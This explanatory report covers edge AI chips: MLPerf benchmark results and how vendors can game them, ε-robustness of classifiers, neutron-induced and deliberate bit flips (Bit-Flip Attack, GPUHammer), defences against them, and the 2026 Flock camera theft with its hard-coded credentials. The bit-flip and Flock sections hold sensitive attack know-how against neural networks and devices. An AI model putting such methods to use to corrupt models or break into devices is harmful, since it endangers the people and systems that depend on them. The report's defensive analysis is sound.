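STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) reports that, in that year's round, a board with the STM32U3, a general-purpose microcontroller, ran the keyword-spotting model more than 48 times a second, or about once every 21 milliseconds. An engineer can conclude that a small speech model does not need a special accelerator and leaves the processor plenty of time for other work. The model also recognized at least 90% of the test recordings, as the benchmark requires. The result does not show how many words it would recognize in a workshop, through a cheap microphone behind a plastic cover.

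A result also depends on the software as much as on the chip. Plumerai (2022), a company that makes inference software, compared official MLPerf results from an earlier round for the same Arm Cortex-M4 chip at the same clock speed. Person detection took between 208.6 and 336.5 milliseconds depending on the software, and image classification took between 173.2 and 389.5. Plumerai had a reason to publish the comparison, since its own software was the fastest in all four tests, but the measurements come from MLPerf. A buyer who chose this chip for its best image classification score but used the slowest software would wait more than twice as long for each image.

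Syntiant (2025) announced that its NDP120, a processor designed for neural networks, led the streaming test with the lowest energy per inference and the highest throughput, at a duty cycle of about 2%. The whole round had only four submitters, so first place is weak evidence of how the chip compares with the rest of the market.

More companies take part in the suites for larger machines. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) counts 30 submitters in the round of 16 September 2026, which covered data centres as well as the edge. The round added an edge test with a coding agent, a language model that works through programming tasks in many steps. Daws's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jetson Thor cut the running time by a factor of 6.4. A buyer also needs the actual times, because the same factor could describe a cut from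 64 minutes to 10 or from 6.4 seconds to 1. Digital Matters concludes from the edge results that software can matter as much as hardware, which fits the older results from the Cortex-M4. It also warns that speed on one model does not reliably predict speed on another, and that submitters tune their systems for the test while most customers run default settings.

### How to game a benchmark

Tuning a device for a benchmark is legitimate if customers can get the same settings, but it becomes gaming if the device behaves differently because it is being tested. For example, a phone's software could recognize a benchmark app by its name or its pattern of work, then raise the processor's clock speed and suspend the limits that save the battery and keep the case cool. The measured speed would be real, but the phone's owner would never get it from other apps. Cruder methods are to swap in an easier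 network, train the model on the test images, or store the answers in advance.

MLPerf's closed division requires submitters to keep the reference design and training data, so they can't use an easier network or extra training. A minimum accuracy limits how much accuracy they can give up for speed. Each system is labeled as available to buy or rent now, required to be available by the next round, or experimental. Each result also comes with links to the submission's code and details of its software and hardware, so competitors can check it for tricks. Syntiant describes the suites as peer-reviewed, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* notes that published results sometimes change.

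Even when the model is fixed, the conditions in which the device runs it can vary. Raising the clock speed does not change the answers, so an accuracy check cannot detect it. An energy measurement can, if it is taken with the same settings as the speed measurement, but fewer than half of the 2025 results for microcontrollers included power. The edge agent test measures accuracy and speed in separate runs, so a system could in principle be set up to give accurate answers in the first and sacrifice accuracy for speed in the second. A reviewer could check for this by saving some answers during the speed run and comparing them with those from the accuracy run.

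The people who write the tests often work for companies whose products are tested. MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* lists Jeremy Holleman as a chair of the working group for the smallest devices. He is also chief scientist at Syntiant, which announced its lead in the group's new streaming test. Such overlaps are common in industry standards, and this one does not show that the test is unfair, but it does make open code and review by competitors more important.

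A buyer's simplest protection is to test the device for an hour instead of a minute, using their own model in their own app, because a device cannot easily detect a test that its maker has never seen.

### Robustness within a distance ε

An MLPerf accuracy score is an average over a fixed set of inputs, so it does not measure how an answer changes when an input changes slightly. ISO/IEC 24029 addresses this. GuardAI, an EU-funded project on edge AI for safety-critical uses, began with 886 standards and chose the two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 for close study. According to *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), the project chose them because Part 1 provides terminology and background on existing methods, and Part 2 provides methodologies for assessing how a network behaves under small disturbances, deliberate attacks and unexpected inputs.

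Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is optional under the EU's AI Act. It is not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it cannot presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

A common definition of robustness uses a distance ε (epsilon). A classifier f is robust within ε of an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ that is no further than ε from x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

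The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may then become up to 0.1 lighter or darker, independently of the others.

For example, a classifier for a two-pixel camera might compute the margin 3a − 2b − 0.5 from pixel values a and b, and answer "pedestrian" if the margin is positive and "cyclist" if it is negative. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the margin is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "pedestrian". If each pixel can change by at most ε, the margin falls most when a gets darker and b gets lighter, each by ε, which lowers it by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The answer therefore cannot change while 5ε is less than 0.5, or ε is below 0.1. At ε = 0.12, this change gives a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, the margin is −0.1, and the classifier answers "cyclist".

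Statistical methods estimate robustness from samples. A tester could change the two pixels at random by up to 0.12 and count how often the answer flips. In this example, about 1.4% of the possible images flip the answer, so a tester who tried 100 random images would have roughly a 23% chance of finding none that do.

Random testing gets worse at finding such cases as images grow. A colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels contains 27,648 numbers. Random changes to them mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all shift the output in the same direction. For a classifier that adds up its inputs with weights of equal size, the worst change moves the margin 288 times as far as a typical random change of the same ε. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation explains why a model can tolerate a noisy sensor and still be easy to fool on purpose.

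Formal methods prove a result for every input within the distance, as the calculation with 5ε did on a small scale. In a network with many layers, a program can track the range of values that each number could take, from the pixels to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" stays above the highest possible score for "cyclist", no permitted change can flip the answer. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the proof fails, the network may therefore be fragile, or the method may just be too coarse. A proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes, so one about exact numbers does not automatically cover an 8-bit version of the network on an accelerator.

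In empirical methods, testers run the system in realistic conditions and record what it does. These tests can include influences that nobody has expressed as a distance, but they cover only the situations the testers try.

Robustness in this sense is also different from being right. A classifier that answers "pedestrian" to everything is perfectly robust at every ε.

### Between the laboratory and the street

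The ε definition covers only a narrow range of changes. A smear on a lens may affect only a few pixels, but if it darkens one of them from 0.9 to 0.2, the change of 0.7 is seven times the limit in a proof for ε = 0.1. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the smear. It also doesn't cover fog, a camera that has slipped on its bracket, or the mirror that reflected sunlight onto a speed-limit sign. Testers can define special sets of changes for some of these cases, such as all rotations up to five degrees, but they have to anticipate each case.

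Heat mainly affects speed. When a chip gets too hot, its control software usually lowers the clock speed to protect it. Suppose a model takes 25 milliseconds per image on a cool chip, which is fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images a second. If the chip slows to 60% of its normal clock speed in a sunlit metal box, and the calculation slows with it, each image takes about 42 milliseconds. The device can then process only 24 images a second and has to drop the rest or fall behind. The model is still as accurate on the images it processes, and a short test on a laboratory bench would not have revealed the slowdown.

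A device that runs on a small solar panel may lose power in the middle of an inference, then have to restart, load the weights and begin again. A latency of 21 milliseconds does not include this delay. As a device ages, its battery holds less charge and its microphone or lens wears, so a result from a new unit gradually becomes less relevant to an installed one. Stray radiation can also flip bits in memory. Neither an MLPerf score nor a robustness proof shows whether someone has opened the case and replaced the model.

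A change of equipment can make a good test result irrelevant, even without heat or dirt. The fetal ultrasound models did far worse on images from a handheld probe than on the hospital's own images, and testing them on more of the hospital's images would not have revealed the problem.

Careful data collection can even widen the gap. In its work on surveillance drones, the GuardAI project followed ISO/IEC 5259-1, a standard on data quality. Mavroyiannos and colleagues describe how the project removed frames with significant motion blur and passed only stable, sharp images on for labelling. That makes sense for labelling, because a person cannot mark the edges of a badly blurred car. But a drone in gusty wind will produce such frames, and a test set drawn from the same collection would contain few of them. Keeping the rejected frames as a separate test set would be a simple remedy, although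 it may be impossible to determine the correct labels for the worst of them.

Some security tests also cover only the model. Mavroyiannos and colleagues list a technical report from ETSI, a European standards body, on security testing of machine-learning components. According to the report's scope, testing should not end with the component, but the report does not focus on how the component works with the rest of the system.

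An owner can do some of this testing by repeating a small test on devices already in service. For a roadside camera, the owner might hold up the same printed signs in January and July, at noon and dusk, and before and after the lens is cleaned, recording the camera's answers, the time per image and the chip's temperature each time. The test would use far fewer images than a benchmark, and its results could not be compared with another company's, but they would come from the actual device, including any scratches it has, in the place where it works.

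## Bit errors in AI chips, by accident and by attack

A roadside camera that read every test sign correctly can later misread a sign because a single bit, one stored 0 or 1, has changed. Most changed bits don't affect a neural network's answer, but a few ruin it. An attacker who can choose which bits to change needs to change surprisingly few.

### How a bit flips

A memory cell holds a bit as a small electrical charge or as the state of a few transistors. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 of them reach each square centimetre of ground at sea level every hour. Most pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one strikes an atom in the silicon, and the fragments leave a trail of charge that flips a nearby cell or disturbs a calculation in progress. This does no lasting damage, and the cell works normally once the device writes a new value to it.

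Designers of battery-powered devices often lower the voltage to save energy, but then less charge holds each bit in place, and slow transistors may not finish an operation before the next clock tick. Ageing has a similar effect because years of heat and current weaken cells and slow transistors. These errors therefore tend to recur in the same place, unlike those caused by neutrons.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits that give a power of two, and 23 bits for the remaining digits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, from which the format subtracts 127. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 126 into 254:

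0.5 = 2^(126 − 127) becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38

A weight of that size is far larger than every other number in its layer. Flipping the lowest bit of the same number would change it by only 0.00000006. Nearly every weight in a network is vulnerable to a flip of its highest exponent bit, because that bit is 0 for all numbers between −2 and 2.

A bit flip can do less damage to an 8-bit integer than to a 32-bit floating-point number. The number 64 is 01000000, and the first bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives 64 − 128 = −64. No single flip can change an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps. *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2021) describes neutron tests of networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can rearrange. An 8-bit integer design completed over six times as many fault-free runs as a 32-bit floating-point one, probably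 partly because the simpler arithmetic needs less circuitry for neutrons to hit.

An error also has to survive the rest of the network to affect the result. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which removes some errors, and rounding to 8 bits removes small ones. In a classifier, an error that leaves the same class with the highest score does not change the prediction.

### Tests in a neutron beam

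Waiting for natural neutrons to cause errors would take far too long, so researchers put chips in a neutron beam. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers. They used ChipIR, a British facility whose beam resembles atmospheric neutrons at about a billion times the intensity, so a second in the beam equals about 34 years at sea level. The chip repeatedly ran neural networks on known inputs, and the researchers compared its outputs with the correct ones. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer kept out of the beam on a two-metre cable, controlled the chip. In 241 hours they delivered as many neutrons as a chip would receive in about 30 million years.

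Rech Junior and colleagues counted crashes separately from silent errors, in which the output is wrong but nothing signals a fault. They called a silent error critical if it changed the class of an object or the number of objects found, or moved an object's position so far that less than half of it overlapped with the correct one.

Engineers express such rates as failures in time (FIT), the number of failures to expect in a billion device-hours. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the measurements convert to about 219 FIT of silent errors at sea level. (The paper's text gives about 270, which does not quite match the value in its own chart.) In a fleet of 100,000 devices that run all year, the owner should expect:

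219 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 100,000 devices × 8,760 hours ≈ 192 silent errors a year

That is about one every two days somewhere in the fleet. But only 0.11% of ResNet-50's silent errors were critical, so the owner would expect one wrong label in about five years. The same calculation gives very different results for other networks on the same chip:

| Network | Task | Silent errors (FIT) | Critical share | Critical errors a year in 100,000 devices |
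|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 235 | 0.06% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 | 0.11% | 0.2 |
| SSD MobileNet v2 | Object detection | 716 | 0.69% | 4 |
| SSD MobileDet | Object detection | 713 | 4.73% | 30 |

Object detectors do worse because they output positions as well as classes, and a small error can shift a position. The calculation assumes that the chips are always busy and leaves out errors in the computer that controls them.

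Most of the errors were tiny. When the researchers ran single convolutions instead of whole networks, 91% of the errors were off by exactly one. Errors on graphics processors (GPUs) tend to be larger and spread over more of the output. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that up to 61% of neutron-induced errors in networks on GPUs were critical.

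Google's *Coral technology* gives much lower rates for the Edge TPU, at 9 FIT for a chip temperature of 55 °C, 27 at 70 °C and 74 at 85 °C. These figures describe how long the chip lasts and show how strongly heat speeds up ageing. They don't cover all errors, so the whole error rate is more than 20 times the 9 FIT figure.

Errors that are rarely critical when a chip runs a classifier can be critical when it controls a robot. Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, tested the same chip in the same beam while it controlled simulated walking robots. The highest total error rate was 176 FIT (114 for silent errors and 62 for crashes), lower than ResNet-50's. But in about 82% of the runs with a silent error, a two-legged walker or a humanoid stopped before the end of its task, most likely because it had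 fallen. A four-legged robot, simulated so that it could not fall sideways, always finished, though usually with the wrong speed or position.

The robots' control software seldom recovered from a single bad command, even though it corrects its course at every step. Most of the critical errors began in the first half of a run, and the robot often walked on for some time, increasingly off balance, before it fell. An image classifier, by contrast, processes each photograph independently.

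Error rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,018 errors on the RK3588, a processor with a built-in AI accelerator. The error rate per neutron was about 100 times that of ResNet-50 on the Coral chip. However, the count includes changes in running time, and some of the recorded changes were improvements in speed or accuracy.

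Nvidia's Jetson modules are hard to place on the same scale. *Sources of Single Event Effects in the NVIDIA Xavier SoC Family* (2022) compares a commercial module with an industrial one, but under proton irradiation. Rech, who worked on the Coral tests, has presented results for the Tegra X1, the chip in an early Jetson, as rates relative to other Nvidia chips, so an owner cannot convert them into errors a year.

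### How many errors a safety standard allows

Two functional-safety standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems more generally, set stricter limits on dangerous hardware failures where a failure could do more harm. For continuously operating functions, IEC 61508 has four levels, with limits ranging from 10,000 FIT at the lowest to 10 FIT at the highest. Bodmann and colleagues cite an ISO 26262 limit of 10 FIT for a car's most critical functions and conclude that the Coral chip exceeds it by up to 18 times.

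The comparison is rough. The limit covers only dangerous failures, so it excludes errors that change nothing and crashes after which the robot stops safely. But it applies to the whole function, so the chip has to share the 10 FIT with the sensors, the power supply and everything else involved.

Counting only critical errors lowers the rate to about 0.2 FIT for ResNet-50 and about 5 for MobileNet, but MobileDet still has about 34. Not all of these errors would be dangerous in a car, since a misplaced box around a parked van may not matter. Whether a chip meets the limit therefore depends on the network it runs, so a maker who changes the network in an update has to repeat the calculation.

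These limits apply to random failures. A failure rate cannot describe an attack, because the attacker chooses which bit to change and when. Separate certification schemes grade resistance to tampering.

### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that flipping a few chosen bits can damage a model far more than flipping many random ones. They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier, after converting its weights to 8-bit integers, about 93 million bits in all. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among the test's 1,000 classes, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

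Their search uses the same mathematics as training, but to increase the network's error. Training calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The search calculates how each bit affects the error and estimates which flip in each layer would increase it most. It then tries these flips one at a time, keeps the most damaging one and repeats the process. It needs the model's weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the correct labels, because the network's own answers before any bits are flipped can be used instead. A thief who has copied the model from one device therefore has most of what the search requires.

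The chance that 13 random flips would hit exactly those 13 bits is about 1 in 10^94. Other combinations would do similar damage, but a neutron beam test could run for centuries without producing one. Reliability engineers can safely average over errors because neutrons hit bits at random. Security engineers have to assume the worst case because an attacker can choose which bits to flip, and a good beam test result provides no evidence about that case.

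Quantization helps much less against an attacker than against neutrons. In Rakin and colleagues' simulations, flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight was enough to disable ResNet-18, so an attacker hardly needs to search for a target. With 8-bit weights, the attacker has to search for the right bits, but then needs to flip only a small number of them. On a smaller network with a simpler task, 7 to 17 flips reduced accuracy from about 92% to below 11%.

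All this assumed that an attacker could flip any bit, but in real memory only some cells flip, and often in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) added this restriction to the search by checking each candidate bit against a map of the weak cells in the target's memory and skipping those the attacker cannot flip.

### Flipping bits with software

Rowhammer flips bits in main memory, which stores them as charge in rows of cells. Repeatedly reading one row makes charge leak from the rows next to it, and a bit flips if enough leaks before the memory's regular refresh. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine, whereas disturbing the supply voltage to get past start-up checks usually requires physical access to the device.

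In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, a decade after researchers learned of the attack. They targeted an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, with its error correction switched off. In the four memory banks they tested, they found only eight bits they could flip.

In an attack on five image classifiers, a single bit flip lowered accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points, depending on the model. The best of these classifiers starts at roughly 80% accuracy, so a fall of 80 points leaves almost none. Their weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

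Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence, and this was enough for a year. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to read the rows beside the target much more often. On the same type of card, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original attack. Across four types of card, they recorded 387 cases of two flips in the same small block of memory and two cases of three flips, all with error correction off.

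With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one left the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also took control of the computer despite the correction, partly because the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and a program can use the corrupted data in that time.

The method is a problem outside data centres too, although the A6000 is not an edge device. It fits the A2 profile, an attacker with control of some software. Phones often run software from strangers, whereas a camera that runs only its maker's software gives a stranger no program from which to launch the attack. *GPUHammer* mentions an earlier attack on phone-type memory through the graphics unit of an Arm processor. It also reports that the number of reads needed to cause a first bit flip has fallen from 139,000 in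 an old type of computer memory to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and edge boards.

### Four protections

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits alongside the data. In the classic scheme, each group of seven bits has check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each check covers a different set of positions. If the bit in position 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, and their sum, 5, is the position to repair. One more check bit lets the memory detect two flips but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and reports no problem.

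On the A6000, the check bits take up 6.25% as much space as the data. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) explains that Nvidia uses measured FIT rates to decide how much error correction a design needs. The Coral chip's input buffers have no error correction.

Error correction in memory also misses faults in the arithmetic. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* found it ineffective at reducing critical errors on GPUs. A likely reason is that most bit errors caused by faults in a GPU's logic affect more than one bit, as *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found by injecting such faults in more than three million hours of simulator time.

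**Range checks** compare a layer's values with the range seen in testing. If they normally lie between −6 and 6, the software can cut anything larger down to 6 or raise an alarm. This takes one comparison per value and stops an error like 1.7 × 10^38 at once. It misses a weight that has gone from 64 to −64, because both are ordinary values, and an attacker searching for damaging bits could limit the search to changes that stay within the range. Designers can also design and train the network itself to tolerate errors. Fernandes Dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) did this without lengthening inference in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, and tested the result in a neutron beam.

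**Redundant execution** means running the same calculation twice and comparing the results, or running it three times and taking a majority vote. It catches most transient errors but takes two or three times the computation, which is usually too much for a battery-powered sensor. If all the runs read the same corrupted weight, they produce the same wrong answer and the comparison misses the error. Separate chips with separate memories avoid this, but chips of different makes may round differently, so the owner has to decide how much difference between results is normal.

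Protecting only the most sensitive part of a network takes less computation than protecting all of it. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that cut an image into patches and then compare the patches with each other. Errors in the later layers rarely changed the answer, but 15–20% of silent errors changed it when they occurred in the first step, which turns the patches into lists of numbers. That step is a tiny part of the computation, so running it twice would add almost no running time. For microcontrollers, *A Lightweight Mitigation Technique for Resource-constrained Devices Executing DNN Inference Models* (Gava, Hanneman and colleagues, 2023) describes a change to how the compiler translates the program, which cut silent errors by up to 83% but increased running time by 32%.

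**Integrity checks** detect changes in the stored weights. The device calculates a short fingerprint of the weights and compares it with one from the approved model. A cryptographic hash is a more reliable fingerprint than a plain sum. If an attacker turns one weight from 64 to −64 and another from −64 to 64, the sum stays the same because the two changes cancel out, but the hash would change.

The check takes time mainly because it has to read the weights again. ResNet-18's weights take up 93 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, so reading them from a memory that delivers a gigabyte a second takes about 12 milliseconds. Checking before every image could halve a camera's speed, but if the check runs only once a minute, the camera can give wrong answers for up to a minute before the error is found. The check also misses errors in the calculations.

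Of the four defenses, a cryptographic check protects best against bit flips that an attacker chooses in the weights, while error correction and range checks are more worthwhile against neutrons. A device that has to withstand both needs more than one of these defenses and a way to recover. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) observed both lost availability and silent errors in an accelerator run from Linux. They conclude that such systems need to check the content of the final output, and that recovery has to reach every place where corrupted data can persist. On a camera, restarting the program may leave a bad weight in the accelerator's memory, so it is safer to cut the power and reload the model from a signed copy.

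## The Flock camera taken from its pole in 2026

A group calling itself stegan0gram pulled down a Flock Safety licence-plate camera from above an American road, copied nearly everything in its storage and gave the files to reporters, who published their findings on 16 September 2026. Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. Its cameras photograph passing vehicles and send the pictures to the company's servers, where police can search the records.

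The news outlets 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together, and Cox wrote 404 Media's account. The nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets also put the files online, which allowed outsiders to examine them. Lee (2026) did so on the first day, in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*.

### A key stored beside the lock

Engineers usually divide a device's storage into partitions, which the operating system treats as separate disks, and can encrypt some but not others. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers could read some of the Flock camera's partitions without a key, including "vendor" and "media". In the media partition, they found a key to another part of the storage, where the camera kept much of its video and still images.

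Encryption gives little protection when the key is stored in readable form on the same device. A phone can wait for its owner to type a passcode before it unlocks its files, but a camera on a pole has to restart by itself after a power cut. It must therefore use a key held in a chip that never reveals it, fetch the key from a remote server, or read it from its own storage, which is the easiest option to build and the weakest.

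Flock had described the system as protected by on-device encryption. Much of the most sensitive storage did stay encrypted, and neither the hackers nor the reporters could read it. The encryption failed where the attackers found the key, and there is no sign that anyone broke the encryption itself.

TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the 27,321 recovered clips have no sound and last one to two seconds each, so together they run for between 8 and 15 hours. It also reports that the camera's logs cover about 21 days, spread over several periods. In that time, the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated about 1.6 million images, an average of 32 per vehicle. It generated about 28 images of a typical vehicle and more than 100 of some.

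Some of the coverage confused the number of images recorded in the camera's logs with the number recovered from it. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, reports that the stolen camera yielded 1.6 million images. According to the joint investigation, that figure comes from the logs and counts the images the camera generated. The hackers did not necessarily recover all of them.

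The clips are still enough to test Flock's claim that footage stays on a camera only briefly after upload. The camera logged about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day, so if each clip shows a different vehicle, the 27,321 clips amount to about eight days of traffic. The logs also suggest that footage accumulated, because they contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full. A poor connection could explain the full storage, since a camera has to keep pictures it cannot send. In that case, how long footage stays on the camera depends on the mobile signal, and an owner cannot treat "briefly" as a security guarantee.

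The same logs recorded tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and restarts. A camera in this state can fail to save pictures for weeks without anyone on the street noticing, and its model's accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

### What the camera computes, and what the server does

The camera has a processor similar to those in midrange smartphones and runs about 20 apps built by Flock. Its software detects vehicles, licence plates, bicycles and people. When it detects a person, it records their position in the picture and a confidence score. The camera then selects the useful frames, crops them and uploads them over a mobile connection. Flock's servers appear to read the plates and identify the vehicles' characteristics.

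The Flock camera is therefore an edge AI device for detection and an ordinary networked camera for everything else. This division greatly reduces the data the camera sends, since it does not have to upload 28 full pictures of every passing car. It also limits what a thief can learn, because the camera holds the software that finds a plate but probably not the software that reads it.

The detector occasionally mistook bumper stickers and other graphics, including an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag, for licence plates. Investigators tested the recovered clips and found people in 11 of them, all riding motorcycles. They found no evidence of active facial recognition.

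A mistaken crop wastes some data, but a misread plate can lead police to stop the wrong driver. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, cites a 2024 analysis by a police department in California, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent to police. This is a share of the alerts, and it does not mean that Flock misreads 71% of plates. Wanted cars are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose that 5 of 50,200 passing vehicles really are on a police list, and that the system misreads one plate in 4,000 in a way that happens to match a listed one:

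false alerts ≈ 50,195 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 12.5

share of false alerts ≈ 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 5) ≈ 71%

A system with these invented numbers would handle more than 99.9% of vehicles without a false alert, but most of its alerts would still be wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, although an officer acting on an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

### "Physical access" as a defence

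Flock had heard about weaknesses in its cameras well before September 2026. In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines took apart the software of a Flock plate reader and documented flaws that could give an attacker root access, or full control of the device's software. In May of that year, Flock acknowledged four types of weakness in its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025): a debug interface left enabled, hard-coded credentials, hard-coded connection details, and code stored without encryption.

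Flock called the weaknesses immaterial because an attacker would need physical access to a camera, which usually hangs several feet above normal height. The company argued that even with access, the attacker could not get the footage because the camera keeps it so briefly. Flock saw no need at that point to fix the cameras already on the street, though it promised to address the flaws through updates and better factory settings. When the researcher published a white paper in November 2025, Flock Safety (2025) repeated the argument about physical access and added that an attacker would need intimate knowledge of the hardware.

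Flock's chief information security officer, Castaldo (2026), accepted in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* that the findings were legitimate but rated them all as low severity. Castaldo wrote that the camera in that research had never been with a customer or received the usual updates, and that most of the findings would have been moot if it had.

The 2026 camera is a better test than the unused unit because it came from a working site. Lee found that its software was built on 5 June 2025, a month after Flock's first security alert. The software still contained built-in credentials, and the storage still had unencrypted partitions. Flock may have sent out later updates that this camera had not received, but the weaknesses were present in a camera that had been in use.

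The public record of the debug-interface flaw is also less reassuring than Flock's description. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) scores the flaw at 6.4 out of 10, which is medium severity, and rates its possible effect on confidentiality as high. The score is that low mainly because an attacker has to touch the device. If the flaw were exploitable over a network and everything else were unchanged, the standard formula would give 8.1, which is high severity. The formula makes the same reduction for every device that an attacker has to touch, whether it is in a locked server room or above a public road.

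The discount is hard to justify for Flock's cameras. Anderson describes a review of local news reports in which the US broadcaster NPR found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states. People had stolen them, sawn them down, driven cars into them, painted them and shot at them. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that an intelligence centre in Wisconsin warned of extensive online talk about ways to destroy the cameras or disrupt their connections. One police department put up a 3D-printed decoy to catch vandals.

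A count of states is not a theft rate, and someone who paints over a lens learns nothing about the software. Most people who attack a camera probably want it gone and have no interest in what it stores. But an owner with many cameras has to consider the chance that at least one falls into skilled hands. Suppose thieves take 100 cameras in a year, and each has a 1% chance of reaching someone who can copy its storage. The chance of at least one copy is:

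1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Flock is right that the need for physical access keeps most attackers out. It also limits how many cameras anyone can copy, which helps protect footage because each camera's footage is different. It does much less to protect anything that all the cameras share, because an attacker can get that by copying a single camera.

### Flock's response in September

Flock first responded to the incident by warning that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. It added that nobody had reported the flaws through its disclosure process and that it did not have enough detail to assess the claims.

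Six days after the reporters published, the company gave a fuller account. Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Security Testing 2026*, summarized a test by the security firm Bishop Fox, whose staff tried to break into Flock's products between January and March 2026 with full access to the source code. They found 36 issues, two of them critical and seven high. Flock has fixed all nine, and Bishop Fox has confirmed the fixes. (The findings that Castaldo lists by severity add up to 28, which leaves eight without a rating.)

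The summary acknowledges that a thief with one of the older cameras could obtain the images stored on it, which Flock had denied in May 2025. Castaldo describes the number of images as limited. Flock's remedy is to add secure boot to these cameras. The stolen camera provides no evidence of whether this works, because its software was seven months old when Bishop Fox began testing.

One medium-rated finding remains open. The first generation of the cameras runs Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. Lee found that the stolen camera's software listed its latest security patches as dating from June 2018. He had no camera to test and describes the stolen one as "probably" vulnerable to the flaws he lists. Flock has decided not to replace the hardware, and Castaldo argues that its engineers can adapt newer patches to the old system. Such patches would not necessarily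 change the date Lee read, so an outsider cannot tell from the date whether the flaws have been fixed. Flock could settle the question by publishing a list of the patches it has adapted and having Bishop Fox check them on a camera from the street.

### One camera and the network behind it

Flock's servers hold far more data than any single camera. Cox describes a national network in which many police departments can search one another's cameras. In Alpharetta, Georgia, more than 2,000 agencies could search the city's records. It therefore matters that the hackers do not seem to have reached the servers. TechSpot notes that the investigation involved no remote breach of Flock's cloud, and the former Secret Service expert in Sinkewicz's article agrees. Castaldo writes that nobody has ever reached the cloud through one of these devices.

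Lee's analysis found that 19 of the 20 Flock apps in the camera's software share a library with a built-in credential for one of the company's servers. Lee suspects that the credential works for other cameras too, but did not test it because connecting without Flock's permission would be illegal. The separation between a stolen camera and the rest of the system may therefore have depended on a credential stored in the camera itself, though nothing in the finding shows that anyone entered the cloud.

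A credential shared by all the cameras is also hard to revoke, because revoking it could cut off the whole fleet until every camera has new software. If each camera has its own credential, the operator can revoke the stolen camera's and leave the others working.

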